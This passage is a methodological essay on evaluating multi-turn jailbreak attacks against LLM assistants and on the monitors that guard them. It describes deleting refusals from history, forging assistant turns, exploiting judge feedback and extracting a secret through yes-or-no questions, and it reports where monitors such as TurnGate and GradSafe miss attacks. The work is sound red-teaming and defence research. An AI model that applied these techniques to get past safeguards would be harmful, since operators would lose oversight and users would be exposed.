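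Attackers can also learn to exploit a judge whose scores they receive. *A Coin Flip for Safety* calls this judge hacking and notes that it can happen unintentionally. The paper lists PAIR as an attack that does not use judge feedback, but PAIR's attacker does see the judge's scores. R³ uses the same judge to guide the attack and to decide whether it succeeded. A second judge, whose scores the attacker never sees, would give a more independent final result.

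A judge can also change its verdict when nothing relevant has changed. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine recent models as judges on 14 tasks covering safety, toxicity, AI-written text and political answers. It reports that their verdicts changed 2 to 9% of the time when the researchers repeated a request, added a random string to the instructions or swapped the order of two arguments. On a five-point scale, a verdict generally counted as changed only if it moved by at least two points.

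The researchers chose items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so these rates would probably be lower on clear refusals. But partial answers and polite deflections are also hard to classify. In an adaptive attack, a different verdict can change every later message, so two runs that start identically may diverge because of the judge alone.

The changes were much larger when someone argued with the judge. Scripted objections changed 25 to 71% of verdicts, and objections written by another model changed 62 to 91%. Most of these changes were away from the correct answer. An evaluator who calls the judge once per reply avoids this problem, but a panel of judges that debate may not. Shen and colleagues use such a panel, in which one model grades, one criticises the verdict and one defends it. The experiments differ too much from this setup to show that the panel is unreliable, but they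 are a reason to compare its verdicts before and after the debate.

*Jagged Judges* found that disagreement among several models voting independently was the best inexpensive sign of an unstable verdict. An evaluator with limited time could have people check the replies the models disagree on first.

### Scoring partial answers

A partial answer can count as a success or a failure, depending on the scale. *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses five levels: clear refusal, indirect refusal, partial compliance, compliance with reservations and full compliance. It counts partial compliance and above as harmful. By that standard, an attack that gets a shop assistant to disclose only MAPLE might count as a success, but the shop's rule requires the whole code to be disclosed.

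The labels also measure whether the model tried to comply, regardless of whether its answer was correct. An assistant that invented a voucher code could therefore receive the highest level. An exact match with the real code is a better test here, but many harmful tasks have no answer that a program can check so easily.

Shen and colleagues measured how much the threshold for success matters. They attacked six models with seven goals each and scored the same 42 attacks in two ways. Their checklist covers whether the answer is complete, contains real values instead of placeholders, and gives enough detail to act on. An attack counts toward the lenient rate if the answer meets any one of these criteria, and toward the strict rate only if it meets all three.

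| Run | Lenient success rate | Strict success rate | Attacks that met only the lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 66.7% | 14 |
| B | 97.6% | 69.0% | 12 |
| C | 97.6% | 78.6% | 8 |

The lenient rate makes the attack look almost perfect, and its narrow range hides differences between runs. The strict rate varied by 12 points, or five attacks, across runs with identical settings. Each category had only one goal, and the judges were checked against human labels only in a small comparison, where they gave a moderately high number of false positives on harmless replies. The gap between the two rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

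Whether memory appears to help an attacker can also depend on the threshold for success. Suppose an attacker with memory obtains the full code from three of ten shop assistants and part of it from another four. Without memory, it obtains three full codes and one partial code. The strict rate, which counts only full codes, is 30% in both cases. The lenient rate, which also counts partial codes, is 70% with memory and 40% without. An evaluator needs to report both rates to show that memory helped the attacker obtain more partial codes but no more full ones.

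When a refusal also discloses part of the code, a judge that can choose only one label will miss either the refusal or the disclosure. Shen and colleagues avoid this by rating the two separately, each from 0 to 1. The shop could do the same by recording whether the assistant refused and how many of the nine characters it has disclosed so far. The count should include characters disclosed in deleted turns.

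## Testing interfaces and safeguards that keep a record of refusals

An attacker can backtrack only if the product lets it change the context the target receives. Even then, the company that runs the product may have a copy of the refused turn, because its servers processed the request. Whether that copy helps the defence depends on how long the company keeps it and which safeguards can access it.

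### Who holds the conversation history

Microsoft's March 2025 post *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think*, by Mark Russinovich, describes an attack on services that accept the conversation history from the user's own software. The attacker inserts an assistant message that the model never wrote, so that the model seems to have already started discussing the forbidden subject. With up to five tries per task, the attack worked on at least six of the ten listed tasks for 18 of 20 models, and on none for the other two, both from the older Llama 2 family.

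Backtracking exploits the same control over the history, but it removes a real message instead of adding a false one. If a customer's program invents a reply in which the shop assistant agrees to share voucher codes, the shop can detect the forgery by checking whether each reply in the history appears in its log. That check would miss a deleted refusal, because all the remaining messages are genuine.

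Microsoft proposes two remedies for invented messages. The service can sign the history with a secret key and check the signature on the next request, or it can keep some of the history on its own servers. Neither necessarily prevents someone from deleting a refusal. If the service signs the history after every reply, the version from just before the refusal also has a valid signature. The service can tell that this version is out of date only if it keeps a record that a later turn existed.

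Storing a chat on the server leaves a similar gap if users can edit the chat. The post lists ChatGPT among the products not susceptible to invented replies, but the researchers who tested Crescendo by hand used ChatGPT's edit function to remove refusals from conversations. Evaluators should therefore test for invented and deleted messages separately.

| Interface | Can the user invent an assistant reply? | Can the user remove a refusal from the target's conversation? | Where a copy of the refusal may remain |
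|---|---|---|---|
| The client sends the whole history | Yes, unless the service checks it | Yes | Logs of earlier requests |
| The service stores the chat but allows editing or regeneration | No | Yes | The replaced version of the chat, if the service keeps it |
| The service also keeps deleted turns for a monitor | No | Yes | The monitor's record |

Editing a refused message replaces both the request and the refusal, so an attacker can use what it learned to reword the request. Regenerating the reply only gives the attacker another answer to the same request. If the shop's website offers neither option, a customer can escape a refusal only by opening a new chat.

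An evaluator can find out which arrangement a product uses by sending a request that the assistant refuses, editing it, and asking the operator which records still contain the original request.

### What a safeguard can observe

A monitor is a safeguard that watches a deployed system. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues distinguish three types by how much they observe. A turn-level monitor inspects only the current message, reply or immediate context. A session-level monitor reads the full history of one session, and a cross-session monitor can link several sessions or branches of one conversation.

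When an attacker backtracks, "the full history of one session" could mean either the conversation currently in the target's context or a log that includes deleted turns. The table shows whether a monitor's input would still contain an earlier refusal. A restart here means clearing the chat without leaving the session.

| What the monitor reads | After an edit | After a restart | In a new session |
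|---|---|---|---|
| The current turn | No | No | No |
| The target's current conversation | No | No | No |
| A log of the session, including deleted turns | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logs of linked sessions, including deleted turns | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the service can tell that the sessions belong together |

A service might also link sessions but store only the final version of each chat. It would then lose a refusal that the user removed by editing the prompt, but keep one in a chat that the user abandoned.

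Each deletion creates a branch, where the conversation continues from an earlier point in a different direction. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues argue that a monitor has to connect branches with a common history or goal, because each may look ordinary by itself. A service that receives the history from the client could look for requests that begin with the same messages and then diverge. Ordinary software also produces such requests when a user regenerates a reply, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of an attack. This part of their work is analysis, and their experiments cover only attacks that follow a single conversation.

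### Keeping a record of refused exchanges

Novikova and colleagues propose that services keep their own records of refused or abandoned exchanges, or summarise them in a short signal that the model or a monitor can read. The defender would then still have a record of a refusal even if the attacker deleted it from the conversation. For the shop, the record might show that the customer has asked for a complete code once, that the assistant refused, and that the refusal disclosed the letters MAPLE.

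They did not test this defence. They write only that systems with such records "may be harder to attack over multiple turns" and leave the question to future work.

The proposal covers two designs that could perform differently. In one, the model reads the record, which partly restores the situation in which the target sees its own refusals. R³ did about 15 points worse in that situation but still succeeded on more than a third of tasks, so this design might weaken such an attack without stopping it. It could also make some models more likely to comply, since the two largest Opus models in the door-in-the-face experiment complied more often after an unrelated refusal. A short summary may also affect a model differently from the refused exchange.

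If only a monitor reads the record, the model's behaviour doesn't change, and the defence depends on how well the monitor interprets repeated refusals. An evaluator could test both designs by running the same attacker against three versions of the service: one with no record, one that shows the record to the model and one that shows it to the monitor.

### TurnGate

*One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes TurnGate, a conversation monitor built on a small language model. Before each new reply reaches the user, TurnGate reads it along with the user's message and the replies already delivered, then passes or blocks it. It aims to block at the first turn where the new reply would give the user enough information to cause harm.

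Suppose the shop assistant has already disclosed MAPLE and the customer asks for the digits. TurnGate should block the draft reply if it contains 4417, because delivering it would complete the code, but it doesn't need to block a refusal. A monitor that reads only the customer's messages cannot tell these cases apart.

To train and test the monitor, Shen, Wei and colleagues generated 8,000 attack dialogues and 8,000 harmless ones about chemistry and cybersecurity. The harmless dialogues use the same technical vocabulary as the attacks, which makes them harder to classify than typical conversations. The table compares TurnGate with other monitors on dialogues not used in training. An attack counts as missed if a monitor has not blocked it by the turn that completes the harmful information.

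| Monitor | What it reads | Attacks missed | Harmless dialogues blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | Conversation and draft reply | 17.7% | 16.6% |
| Same base model, trained with one label per dialogue | Conversation and draft reply | 8.9% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted as a monitor | Conversation and draft reply | 78.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted as a monitor | User messages only | 41.2% | 35.2% |
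| Llama Guard 3 | Conversation and draft reply | 99.8% | 0.2% |

A monitor can read the whole conversation and still miss attacks. Llama Guard 3, a widely used safety classifier, almost never blocked anything, and GPT-5.2 missed more attacks when it could read the replies than when it read only the user's messages. The two GPT-5.2 monitors had different instructions, however, so the extra text may not be the cause. TurnGate blocked 41.4% of attacks at exactly the right turn and another 40.9% too early.

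Shen, Wei and colleagues then tested TurnGate against a live attacker that backtracks or changes direction when the monitor blocks a reply or the target gives no useful answer. The attacker succeeded on 26% of tasks with one round of five attempts per task, and on just under 68% with five rounds, compared with about 77% against the best competing monitor. If each round had an independent 26% chance of success, at least one of five would succeed 78% of the time, so the extra rounds alone could explain the increase.

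This attacker keeps a record of what failed, but TurnGate, as the paper defines it, receives only the delivered history. Blocked replies never enter that history, so the monitor has no record that it has already blocked the same attacker. Giving TurnGate a count or summary of blocked turns would directly test the proposal by Novikova and colleagues.

TurnGate probably benefited from being tested against the same attack program that generated its training data. It reduced a different program's success rate by less. It also performed worse on subjects it wasn't trained on. A version trained only on chemistry missed 50.3% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 20.8% for a version trained on cybersecurity.

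### TRACE and other conversation-level defences

A defence can also work inside the model that answers the user. In *TRACE* (Trajectory Aware Reasoning for Multi-Turn Adversarial Conversation Evaluation), Miah, Anika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to write a short assessment before each reply. The model first checks for 11 signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or continued pressure after a refusal. It then scores the plausibility of a harmless reading and a hostile reading of the conversation, rates the risk from 1 to 5, and decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or decline.

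Seven multi-turn attacks on 120 held-out tasks succeeded an average of 14.5% of the time against the trained model, compared with 74.9% against the original model and 31.4% against STAIR, the best alternative. Crescendo succeeded 14.2% of the time, somewhat more often than against STAIR (10.0%). Two attack programs that had not contributed training data succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time.

The defended model also fully answered 93.3% of sensitive but harmless requests, almost the same share as the original model and far more than STAIR's 53.1%. But these requests were single prompts, so the result doesn't show how often the model would wrongly refuse someone in the middle of a long, sensitive conversation.

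The model flagged manipulation on 4% of first attack turns, rising to 85% of seventh turns. Some of this rise may come from selection. Attacks end when they succeed, so later turns come disproportionately from attacks the model was already resisting.

The attack programs respond to what the target writes, but their designers did not build them to defeat this defence. Miah and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the format of the assessment might manipulate it. Retries also weakened the defence. A separate program that attacked with single prompts succeeded on 11.7% of tasks within three attempts and 38.3% within ten.

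The model checks its own conversation for pressure after a refusal, so an attacker who deleted the refusal would remove that sign. Other signs, such as escalation across accepted turns, could remain. A record of deleted refusals might therefore strengthen this defence, though the study did not test one.

A different defence, also called *TRACE* (Trajectory Return Attribution and Contrastive Erasure), retrains the model on single-turn examples and keeps no record of the conversation. Across five models retrained this way, the average multi-turn attack success rate was 28.98%. On Qwen-3.6-27B, every competing method raised the average multi-turn success rate from the original model's 47.14% to between 54.68% and 59.40%. Safety training on single prompts can therefore make a model easier to attack over several turns.

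*THRD* (2026) describes a safeguard that requires no training. One part judges whether the conversation as a whole shows malicious intent. Another evaluates each reply after the user has received it, and the safeguard uses that verdict in its decision on the next turn. If the service stored the verdict separately from the conversation, deleting the turn would not erase it. The stored verdicts would be close to a record of refused exchanges, but they would show whether each reply was safe, not whether the model refused.

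According to *Cognitive Firewall* (2026), *THRD* combines its judgments into one score that gives less weight to older turns. *Cognitive Firewall* objects to reducing a conversation to a single number. A simple average, for example, can hide a high-risk turn. If nine turns have a risk of 0.1 and one has a risk of 0.9, the average is 0.18, which is lower than for a conversation in which every turn has a risk of 0.2. *Cognitive Firewall* instead checks intent, context and consistency separately before the model replies, and blocks the turn if any check fails. A fourth check examines the output.

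### Detectors that weaken over long conversations

More history can also make a detector worse. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta and Masoudi, 2026) examines GradSafe, a detector that calculates how a model's parameters would have to change to make the model begin its reply with "Sure". For openly unsafe requests, these changes tend to follow a common pattern, and GradSafe measures how closely the changes for a new input match it.

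The researchers compared 537 attacks written by people with 2,000 real conversations of similar length. They used AUC to measure how reliably attacks scored higher than ordinary conversations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.81 when GradSafe scored each user message separately, 0.76 when it scored them in groups of three, and 0.74 when it scored them all together. Sheta and Masoudi suggest that harmless messages dilute the signal from the few revealing ones.

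The order reversed on Qwen2.5-7B, where scoring everything together gave the best AUC, though only 0.59. Dilution may therefore depend on the model, so an evaluator cannot assume that either a short or a long window works better.

Successful Crescendo attacks were harder to detect. Against Llama 3.1, the AUC was 0.50 for separate messages and 0.32 for the full set, where attacks usually scored lower than ordinary conversations. GradSafe reads only the user's messages, which can be neutral in a Crescendo attack while the harmful content appears in the replies. Adding more user messages cannot supply that content, but a monitor such as TurnGate at least has access to it.

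Sheta and Masoudi also found that the choice of harmless conversations can make a detector look far better than it is. They used polite synthetic chats about subjects such as cooking and travel to set a threshold that flagged 8.7% of them. The same threshold flagged 90.9% of the real conversations. A few of those contained jailbreak templates, so not every flag was a mistake, but the rate is still too high for practical use.

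Conversation length can also inflate a detector's score. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tried to predict whether a Crescendo attack would succeed from the path of its messages' embeddings, which represent meaning as numbers. The AUC was 0.991 on 7,525 attacks, but failed attacks usually ran for the full eight turns, while successful ones took 3.3 on average. When the researchers kept only attacks that lasted at least six turns and used just the first six turns of each, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. The test included only attacks, so neither AUC measures how well the method would distinguish attackers from customers.

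### The cost to ordinary users

Customers also rephrase requests that have been refused. Suppose a customer's emailed voucher doesn't work and they ask the assistant to confirm the code. The assistant mistakes this for an attempt to obtain a code and refuses, so the customer edits the message to add an order number and tries again. A rule that counts refusals and edits would treat this customer like an attacker.

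Plain rephrasing is also a poor sign of a capable attacker, since it barely raised the success rate in the comparison by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues. A rule that flags it may catch frustrated customers and weak attackers but miss attackers who change their approach. The user's next request and how much the assistant has disclosed should be more informative than the number of refusals.

Even a fairly accurate rule produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 conversations, 1,000 of them attacks, a rule that flags 80% of the attacks and 2% of the rest would flag 800 attacks and 19,980 other conversations.

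| | Attacks | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 19,980 | 20,780 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 979,020 | 979,220 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 800 of the 20,780 flagged conversations (3.8%) are attacks. For at least half the flags to be correct, the rule could flag no more than about 0.08% of ordinary conversations.

At TurnGate's measured rates, the same traffic would produce 823 correct flags and about 166,000 false ones, or roughly one correct flag in 200. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because TurnGate's harmless test dialogues were chosen to resemble attacks. Still, it shows why operators need to know a monitor's false-alarm rate on their own traffic before they let it block people automatically.

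An operator can use the first rule to choose which conversations to check more closely. If a second check keeps 90% of the 800 attacks and 5% of the 19,980 false alarms, 720 attacks and 999 false alarms remain. About 42% of the remaining flags are then correct, but the two checks together miss 280 attacks instead of 200. If both checks make the same kinds of mistakes, the second will remove fewer false alarms than in this example.

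Linking sessions makes false alarms last longer. A customer who has 50 conversations, each with an independent 2% chance of a false flag, has a 64% chance of being falsely flagged at least once. If the shop keeps flags indefinitely and treats any earlier flag as suspicious, it will eventually suspect most of its regular customers. Letting flags expire would limit this harm, but the shop would then have no record of an earlier flag if an attacker returned after it expired.

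### Privacy and retention

A monitor can only use history that the service keeps. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026), a study of harmful stories that users build over several image requests, recommends that providers keep the user's inputs in sequence and assess their combined meaning before carrying out each new request. Platforms without the full session have to examine the finished story, when the harm may already have occurred. The study concerns image generation, but monitoring text depends on history in the same way.

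Keeping deleted turns raises another privacy problem. A customer may edit a message because it contained a card number or a medical detail, and may reasonably expect the original to be deleted. If the shop keeps the original for safety monitoring, it should say so and restrict who can read it. Linking sessions reveals even more about a customer, and on a shared account it can attribute one person's refused requests to another.

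The shop could store less by keeping a compact record of the type of request, the time, whether the assistant refused and how many characters of a code it disclosed, without the customer's words. But staff couldn't tell from that record alone whether the refusal judge had made a mistake. One compromise is to keep the full text for a few days, so that staff can check disputed flags, and to keep the compact record for longer.

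The retention period limits what the monitor can detect. If the shop deletes its records after 24 hours, an attacker who returns two days later looks like a new customer. An evaluator who tests for only one afternoon would miss this, so the test should include an attacker who returns after the records have been deleted.

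## Designing, running and reporting the evaluation

The interface, the budget and the judge can each change a success rate by tens of percentage points. An evaluator should therefore fix them before the first run, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results.

### The claim and the interface

To be testable, a claim that the shop assistant is "safe against multi-turn attacks" must include the attacker's access, the budget and the outcome. An example is "a customer who sends up to 20 messages on the shop's website gets the code from fewer than 10% of the assistants", which requires a test of the real product. A claim about memory compares two attackers, such as "with 20 messages each, an attacker that remembers refused requests gets more codes than one that forgets them". Testing it requires an experiment in which only the memory changes.

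A test of a product needs the model version, instructions, filters and chat functions that customers get. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave human testers a chat window in which they could not edit the model's earlier replies, because malicious users are likely to have similar access.

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an attack program of the same name that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in its models. In one test, they left out the safeguards that surround a deployed model, which they say inflates the success rate. In another, GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI agent that runs a vending machine, then attacked the real agent. It achieved all three goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. An attacker can therefore do much of its searching in a simulation,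 but evaluators still need to test the attack on the real system before making a claim about the product.

Before the test, the evaluator can check that deleting a turn removes it from the conversation history. They tell the assistant a random word, delete that turn and ask for the word. If the assistant gives it, the deletion didn't work. They then repeat the check without the deletion, and this time the assistant should give the word. Asking for the word in a new run shows whether anything carries over between runs.

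### Tasks and the success rule

Each version of the shop assistant should have its own random code. If a code from one version appears in the attacker's messages to another, the evaluator knows that information leaked between runs.

Near-identical tasks add less information than distinct ones. Li, Han and colleagues published 537 conversations, but these cover only 406 distinct goals by the measure Song and colleagues use.

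Two control tasks help detect faults. In the first, the assistant has no code in its instructions, so any recorded success is an error. In the second, the assistant has instructions to give its code to anyone who asks, so an attacker that fails isn't working properly.

The success rule also needs to account for indirect leaks. In one example, GPT-Red found a secret PIN by asking questions that each ruled out some of the remaining possibilities. Fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a four-digit number, and none of them has to contain it. A rule that looks for the whole voucher code in a reply would miss such a leak. The evaluator can instead let the attacker submit one guess at the end of each run and compare it with the real code.

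### When fixed transcripts are enough

PyRIT can run fixed scripts as well as adaptive attacks, according to Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks*, a guide to the toolkit. A script is enough to check whether an update made a model worse, or to cover many subjects with few resources. It can also measure how a refusal in the conversation history affects the target's next reply, but not how much remembering that refusal helps the attacker.

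*MultiBreak*, a collection of attack scripts, suits broad comparisons because it covers 26 categories of harm. But Song and colleagues tested each script on four open-weight models and generally kept it only if it succeeded in at least 75% of model-judge pairs, so high success rates on related models are partly due to this selection.

Li, Han and colleagues' collection, Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks (MHJ), contains 2,912 messages written by people. Up to three experienced testers worked on each task, for up to 30 minutes each, without seeing one another's attempts. They attacked four versions of Llama-3-8B with added defences. Against three of these, the testers' success rate on the 240 *HarmBench* tasks was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated single-prompt attacks combined. Li, Han and colleagues caution against comparing the two directly, because the testers had several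 turns and no limit on the number of messages.

MHJ contains only successful conversations, so evaluators can't use it to measure how many attempts failed after a refusal. Li, Han and colleagues also removed the models' replies before publishing the dataset, so evaluators can replay the human messages only as a fixed script.

Old scripts may also become less effective. Song and colleagues replayed MHJ against GPT-5, and one judge counted 8.7% of the conversations as successful, compared with 32.4% of 880 newly generated scripts. A second judge found a smaller gap, 42.2% against 54.9%. The age of the scripts may explain part of the difference, but so may the models they were originally written for.

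### When a live attacker is needed

To support a claim about an adversary who learns from refusals, an evaluation needs a live attacker. GPT-Red is an advanced example, which OpenAI trained mainly on prompt injection alongside a group of target models. In each training round, GPT-Red tested drafts of an attack on a target, revised them and submitted a final version. The program discarded the target's earlier exchanges before inserting that version, so GPT-Red could remember failed drafts that the target no longer saw.

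Wallace and colleagues also tested an attacker model without this training, comparing independent attempts with the same number of queries in which the attacker saw the results of its earlier attempts. It succeeded more often when it saw those results, especially with many queries. This supports giving the attacker memory, but the feedback could include judges' comments and the probabilities the target assigned to its words, so the gain may not come from remembering refusals alone.

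Replaying recorded attacks on a new target can understate how vulnerable it is. An early version of GPT-Red learned to attack nine models, and the attacks it found against one did not always work on the others.

A low success rate for a trained attacker can also be misleading. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time in one set of tests, but OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. Evaluators should therefore add an attacker that played no part in the target's training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, so it is not yet a thorough test of the attacks described here.

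The attacker's model version, instructions and settings should stay fixed throughout the test. Microsoft recommends an attacker model without content moderation, because a moderated one may refuse to write the messages. The log should distinguish the attacker's refusals from the target's.

### The budget and the judge

Zhang and colleagues limited the number of turns, retries, messages to the target and strategies in each attack. The limit on messages, or query budget, matters most for a memory test. Li, Han and colleagues instead limited the testers' time, and Wallace and colleagues plotted one set of results against the number of tokens the attacker model processed. An evaluator who records messages, time and tokens can compare results with more of these studies.

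The evaluator should validate the judge separately for every target. Song and colleagues compared two judges with human verdicts and found that neither was reliable on all five targets. The table shows three of the targets. A false positive is a harmless reply that the judge marked as harmful.

| Target | Llama Guard, agreement with people | Llama Guard, false positives | GPT judge, agreement with people | GPT judge, false positives |
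|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 77.2% | 60.0% | 13.4% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 2.4% | 45.6% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.2% | 0% | 91.3% | 18.2% |

A judge with a low false-positive rate can still be inaccurate. The GPT judge had no false positives on DeepSeek-7B, but it disagreed with people about most replies because it missed most of the harmful ones. High agreement with people doesn't show that a judge is accurate either. Llama Guard agreed with them on 77.2% of DeepSeek-7B's replies, but most of the model's replies were harmful, so a judge that marked everything as harmful would also have agreed often.

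Microsoft's guide contains two examples that an evaluator should not copy without changes. In one, the target judges its own replies. In the other, the judge gives the top score for step-by-step instructions to a reply that reads mostly like a survey of tools and their history.

Automated rule checks can also fail. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the target's instructions banned Unicode symbols, so when an attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, the checking program counted the answer as a violation. People should therefore read a sample of successes, failures and deleted turns from every version of the attack, without knowing which version produced them. The refusal judge needs its own check because it determines what each side sees.

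### A four-arm test

To separate the effects of deletion and memory, an evaluator can test the attack with and without each. This gives four test arms, including the one that Novikova and colleagues left out, in which the refusal stays in the target's context but not in the attacker's memory.

In this example, the evaluator builds 100 versions of the shop assistant and runs each arm once on every version. A run ends when the attacker submits its guess, after at most 20 messages. All four arms use the same refusal judge, and a program then shows or hides each refused turn. Answered turns always stay visible to both sides. The evaluator sets no separate limit on deletions, because the arms would become more alike once the program stopped deleting. The attacker's instructions differ only in what its record contains, and every attacker knows how many messages it has left.

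The evaluator should run the arms in random order within each task, so that if the developer updates the model halfway through, the change won't affect one arm much more than the others.

These results are invented. Each number is the percentage of assistants whose code the attacker obtained.

| | Attacker forgets | Attacker remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Refused turn kept | 18% | 26% |
| Refused turn deleted | 32% | 52% |

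Deletion adds 14 points if the attacker forgets (32 - 18) and 26 if it remembers (52 - 26). Its main effect is the average of the two:

(14 + 26) / 2 = 20 points

Memory adds 8 points if the refused turn stays (26 - 18) and 20 if the program deletes it (52 - 32), so its main effect is

(8 + 20) / 2 = 14 points

The interaction is the difference between memory's two effects:

20 - 8 = 12 points

If the effects added up, the attacker with both advantages would succeed on 18 + 14 + 8 = 40% of the assistants. It succeeds on 52%, so in this example each advantage makes the other more useful. For a shop whose customers can't delete turns, the relevant figure is the 8 points that memory adds without backtracking, not memory's average effect of 14 points.

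### How certain the results are

A review cited in *EvalSafetyGap* found that only 16% of 445 benchmark articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Omitting them can hide a lot of uncertainty when the set of tasks is small.

For a single success rate, a common choice is the Wilson interval. If p is the measured rate, n is the number of tasks and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are

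[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 - p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The formula gives an interval of about 36 to 80% for R³'s nine successes on 15 Crescendo tasks, and about 17 to 34% for its 22 successes on 90 *HarmBench* tasks in a single run against GPT-4o. The larger set gives a much narrower interval, but its upper limit is still twice the lower one.

When two attackers face the same tasks, the evaluator should compare them task by task. The 52% and 32% rates in the example could come from these invented outcomes:

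| | Forgetting attacker succeeded | Forgetting attacker failed |
|---|---|---|
| Remembering attacker succeeded | 24 | 28 |
| Remembering attacker failed | 8 | 40 |

The attackers had the same outcome on 64 tasks. On the other 36, the remembering attacker alone succeeded 28 times and the forgetting one 8 times. If b and c are these two counts, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c - (b - c)²/n) / n = √(36 - 4) / 100 = 0.057

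The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 9 to 31 points. If the evaluator ignored the pairing, the interval would be wider, at 7 to 33 points.

The interaction is harder to measure, because it combines the uncertainty of two differences. Suppose that with refusals kept, the remembering attacker alone succeeded on 16 tasks and the forgetting one alone on 8. That difference has a standard error of 0.048. If the two effects of memory are unrelated across tasks, the interaction has a standard error of

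√(0.057² + 0.048²) = 0.074

The interaction's interval runs from about -3 to 27 points, so 100 tasks are enough to show that memory helps when the program deletes refusals, but not that deletion makes memory more useful. With 400 tasks and the same rates, the interval would shrink to about 5 to 19 points. In a real test, the evaluator should calculate the interaction for each task and calculate the interval from the spread of those values, since the two effects may be related.

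### Runs and tasks that depend on each other

All these intervals assume independent tasks. Repeated runs break this assumption, because successes cluster on easier tasks. If outcomes on the same task have a correlation of 0.5, five runs on each of 15 tasks give about as much information as 25 independent runs, not 75:

75 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 25

Novikova and colleagues warn that statistical tests can find differences too easily if they treat every turn as independent, so they grouped turns by task when comparing runs that had stalled at different scores.

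Dependence is worse if the attacker carries lessons from one task to the next. Suppose the attacker can discover a certain tactic only by attacking one weak shop assistant out of ten, but the tactic then works on all of them. The attacker gets all ten codes if the weak assistant comes first, but only one if it comes last. The Wilson intervals would be 72 to 100% and 2 to 40%, which don't overlap, although the attacker and the assistants are the same in both cases.

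In such a test, one whole sequence of tasks counts as one observation. Wallace and colleagues ran a test of this kind with ten tasks, in which the attacker also chose which task to try next. They ran each attacker three times from a fresh start and reported the average and the range, which gives three independent observations per attacker, not 30. If an evaluator uses several random task orders, both attackers should get the same ones.

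### Logging and signs of a faulty run

An evaluator who keeps only the final conversations can't reconstruct a test with deletions. The log should contain:

- every request exactly as the target received it, with the reply and any stop reason
- the attacker's input, output and record at each turn
- every deleted branch, the point where it began and the reason for the deletion
- the judge's input, verdict and explanation for each reply
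- model versions, settings, times, errors and automatic resends
- the running totals of messages and tokens
- the moments at which the program cleared each side's memory

PyRIT can print deleted branches and the attacker's own conversation, and Microsoft turns on both options in its Crescendo demonstration. The demonstration also passes each message through an emoji converter, so the log should contain both the original and the converted text.

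Evaluators can't count on recreating missing replies later. Novikova and colleagues note that fixing the random seed in a commercial interface doesn't guarantee the same output. Setting the temperature to zero may not help either. At temperature zero, the success rate Song and colleagues measured against Llama 3.1 8B still rose from 59% on the first try to 90% within ten tries.

A short pilot with the control tasks can reveal many faults before the main test.

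| Sign | Possible fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker with memory sends nearly identical messages | The attacker never received its updated record | The record and the attacker's next input |
| A code from an earlier assistant appears in a later run | Information leaked between runs | When the program cleared each memory |
| The target mentions a deleted request | The deletion failed | The request sent and any history the service stores |
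| The target can't recall a turn it should have | The target never received the intended history | The list and order of messages |
| The judge records a success on the assistant without a code | The judge accepted an invented code | The guess and the success rule |
| One arm sends far fewer messages without more successes | The program crashed or the attacker refused to continue | Errors and the attacker's output |

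Repetition is a warning sign only in the arms where the attacker remembers its refused messages.

If a fault affects one run, the evaluator should repeat that task in all four arms, because repeating only failed runs would give some attackers extra chances. The evaluator should write the rule for excluding runs before the test and report how many runs were excluded.

### What to report

Novikova and colleagues recommend that reports of multi-turn attacks specify the query budget, the backtracking policy and the judge. Someone who wants to repeat a memory test also needs to know what each side remembered. For the four-arm test, the evaluator could report:

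| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Interface | Direct access with the shop's instructions and filters; the test program sends the full history |
| Target | Exact model version and settings |
| Target's memory | Refused turns kept in two arms and deleted in two |
| Attacker's memory | Current run only; refused turns remembered in two arms and forgotten in two |
| Backtracking rule | Delete the latest turn if the refusal judge marks it as refused; no separate limit |
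| Queries | At most 20 per run, including deleted turns, plus the total each arm sent |
| Judge | Exact match for the final guess; a separate refusal judge with its measured error rates |
| Stopping rule | The run ends when the attacker submits its guess, after at most 20 messages |
| Resets | The program clears both memories before every run |
| Results | All four rates, intervals, paired outcomes, partial codes and excluded runs |

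The result summaries in Microsoft's guide list the goal, the type of attack, the number of turns, the time taken and the final score with its explanation. They don't list deleted turns or the attacker's memory, so an evaluator has to add both.

Developers' disclosures are difficult to compare, and *EvalSafetyGap* found no broad safety protocol that developers apply consistently to leading models. OpenAI's account of GPT-Red helps by showing how success changes with the number of queries and describing what the attacker can see. OpenAI says that some training tasks involve "stateful" multi-turn conversations, but doesn't specify whether refused turns remain in them. Similarly, a multi-turn success rate in the system card published with a new model means little for a memory test unless the developer also discloses the number of retries and what happened to the refused turns.
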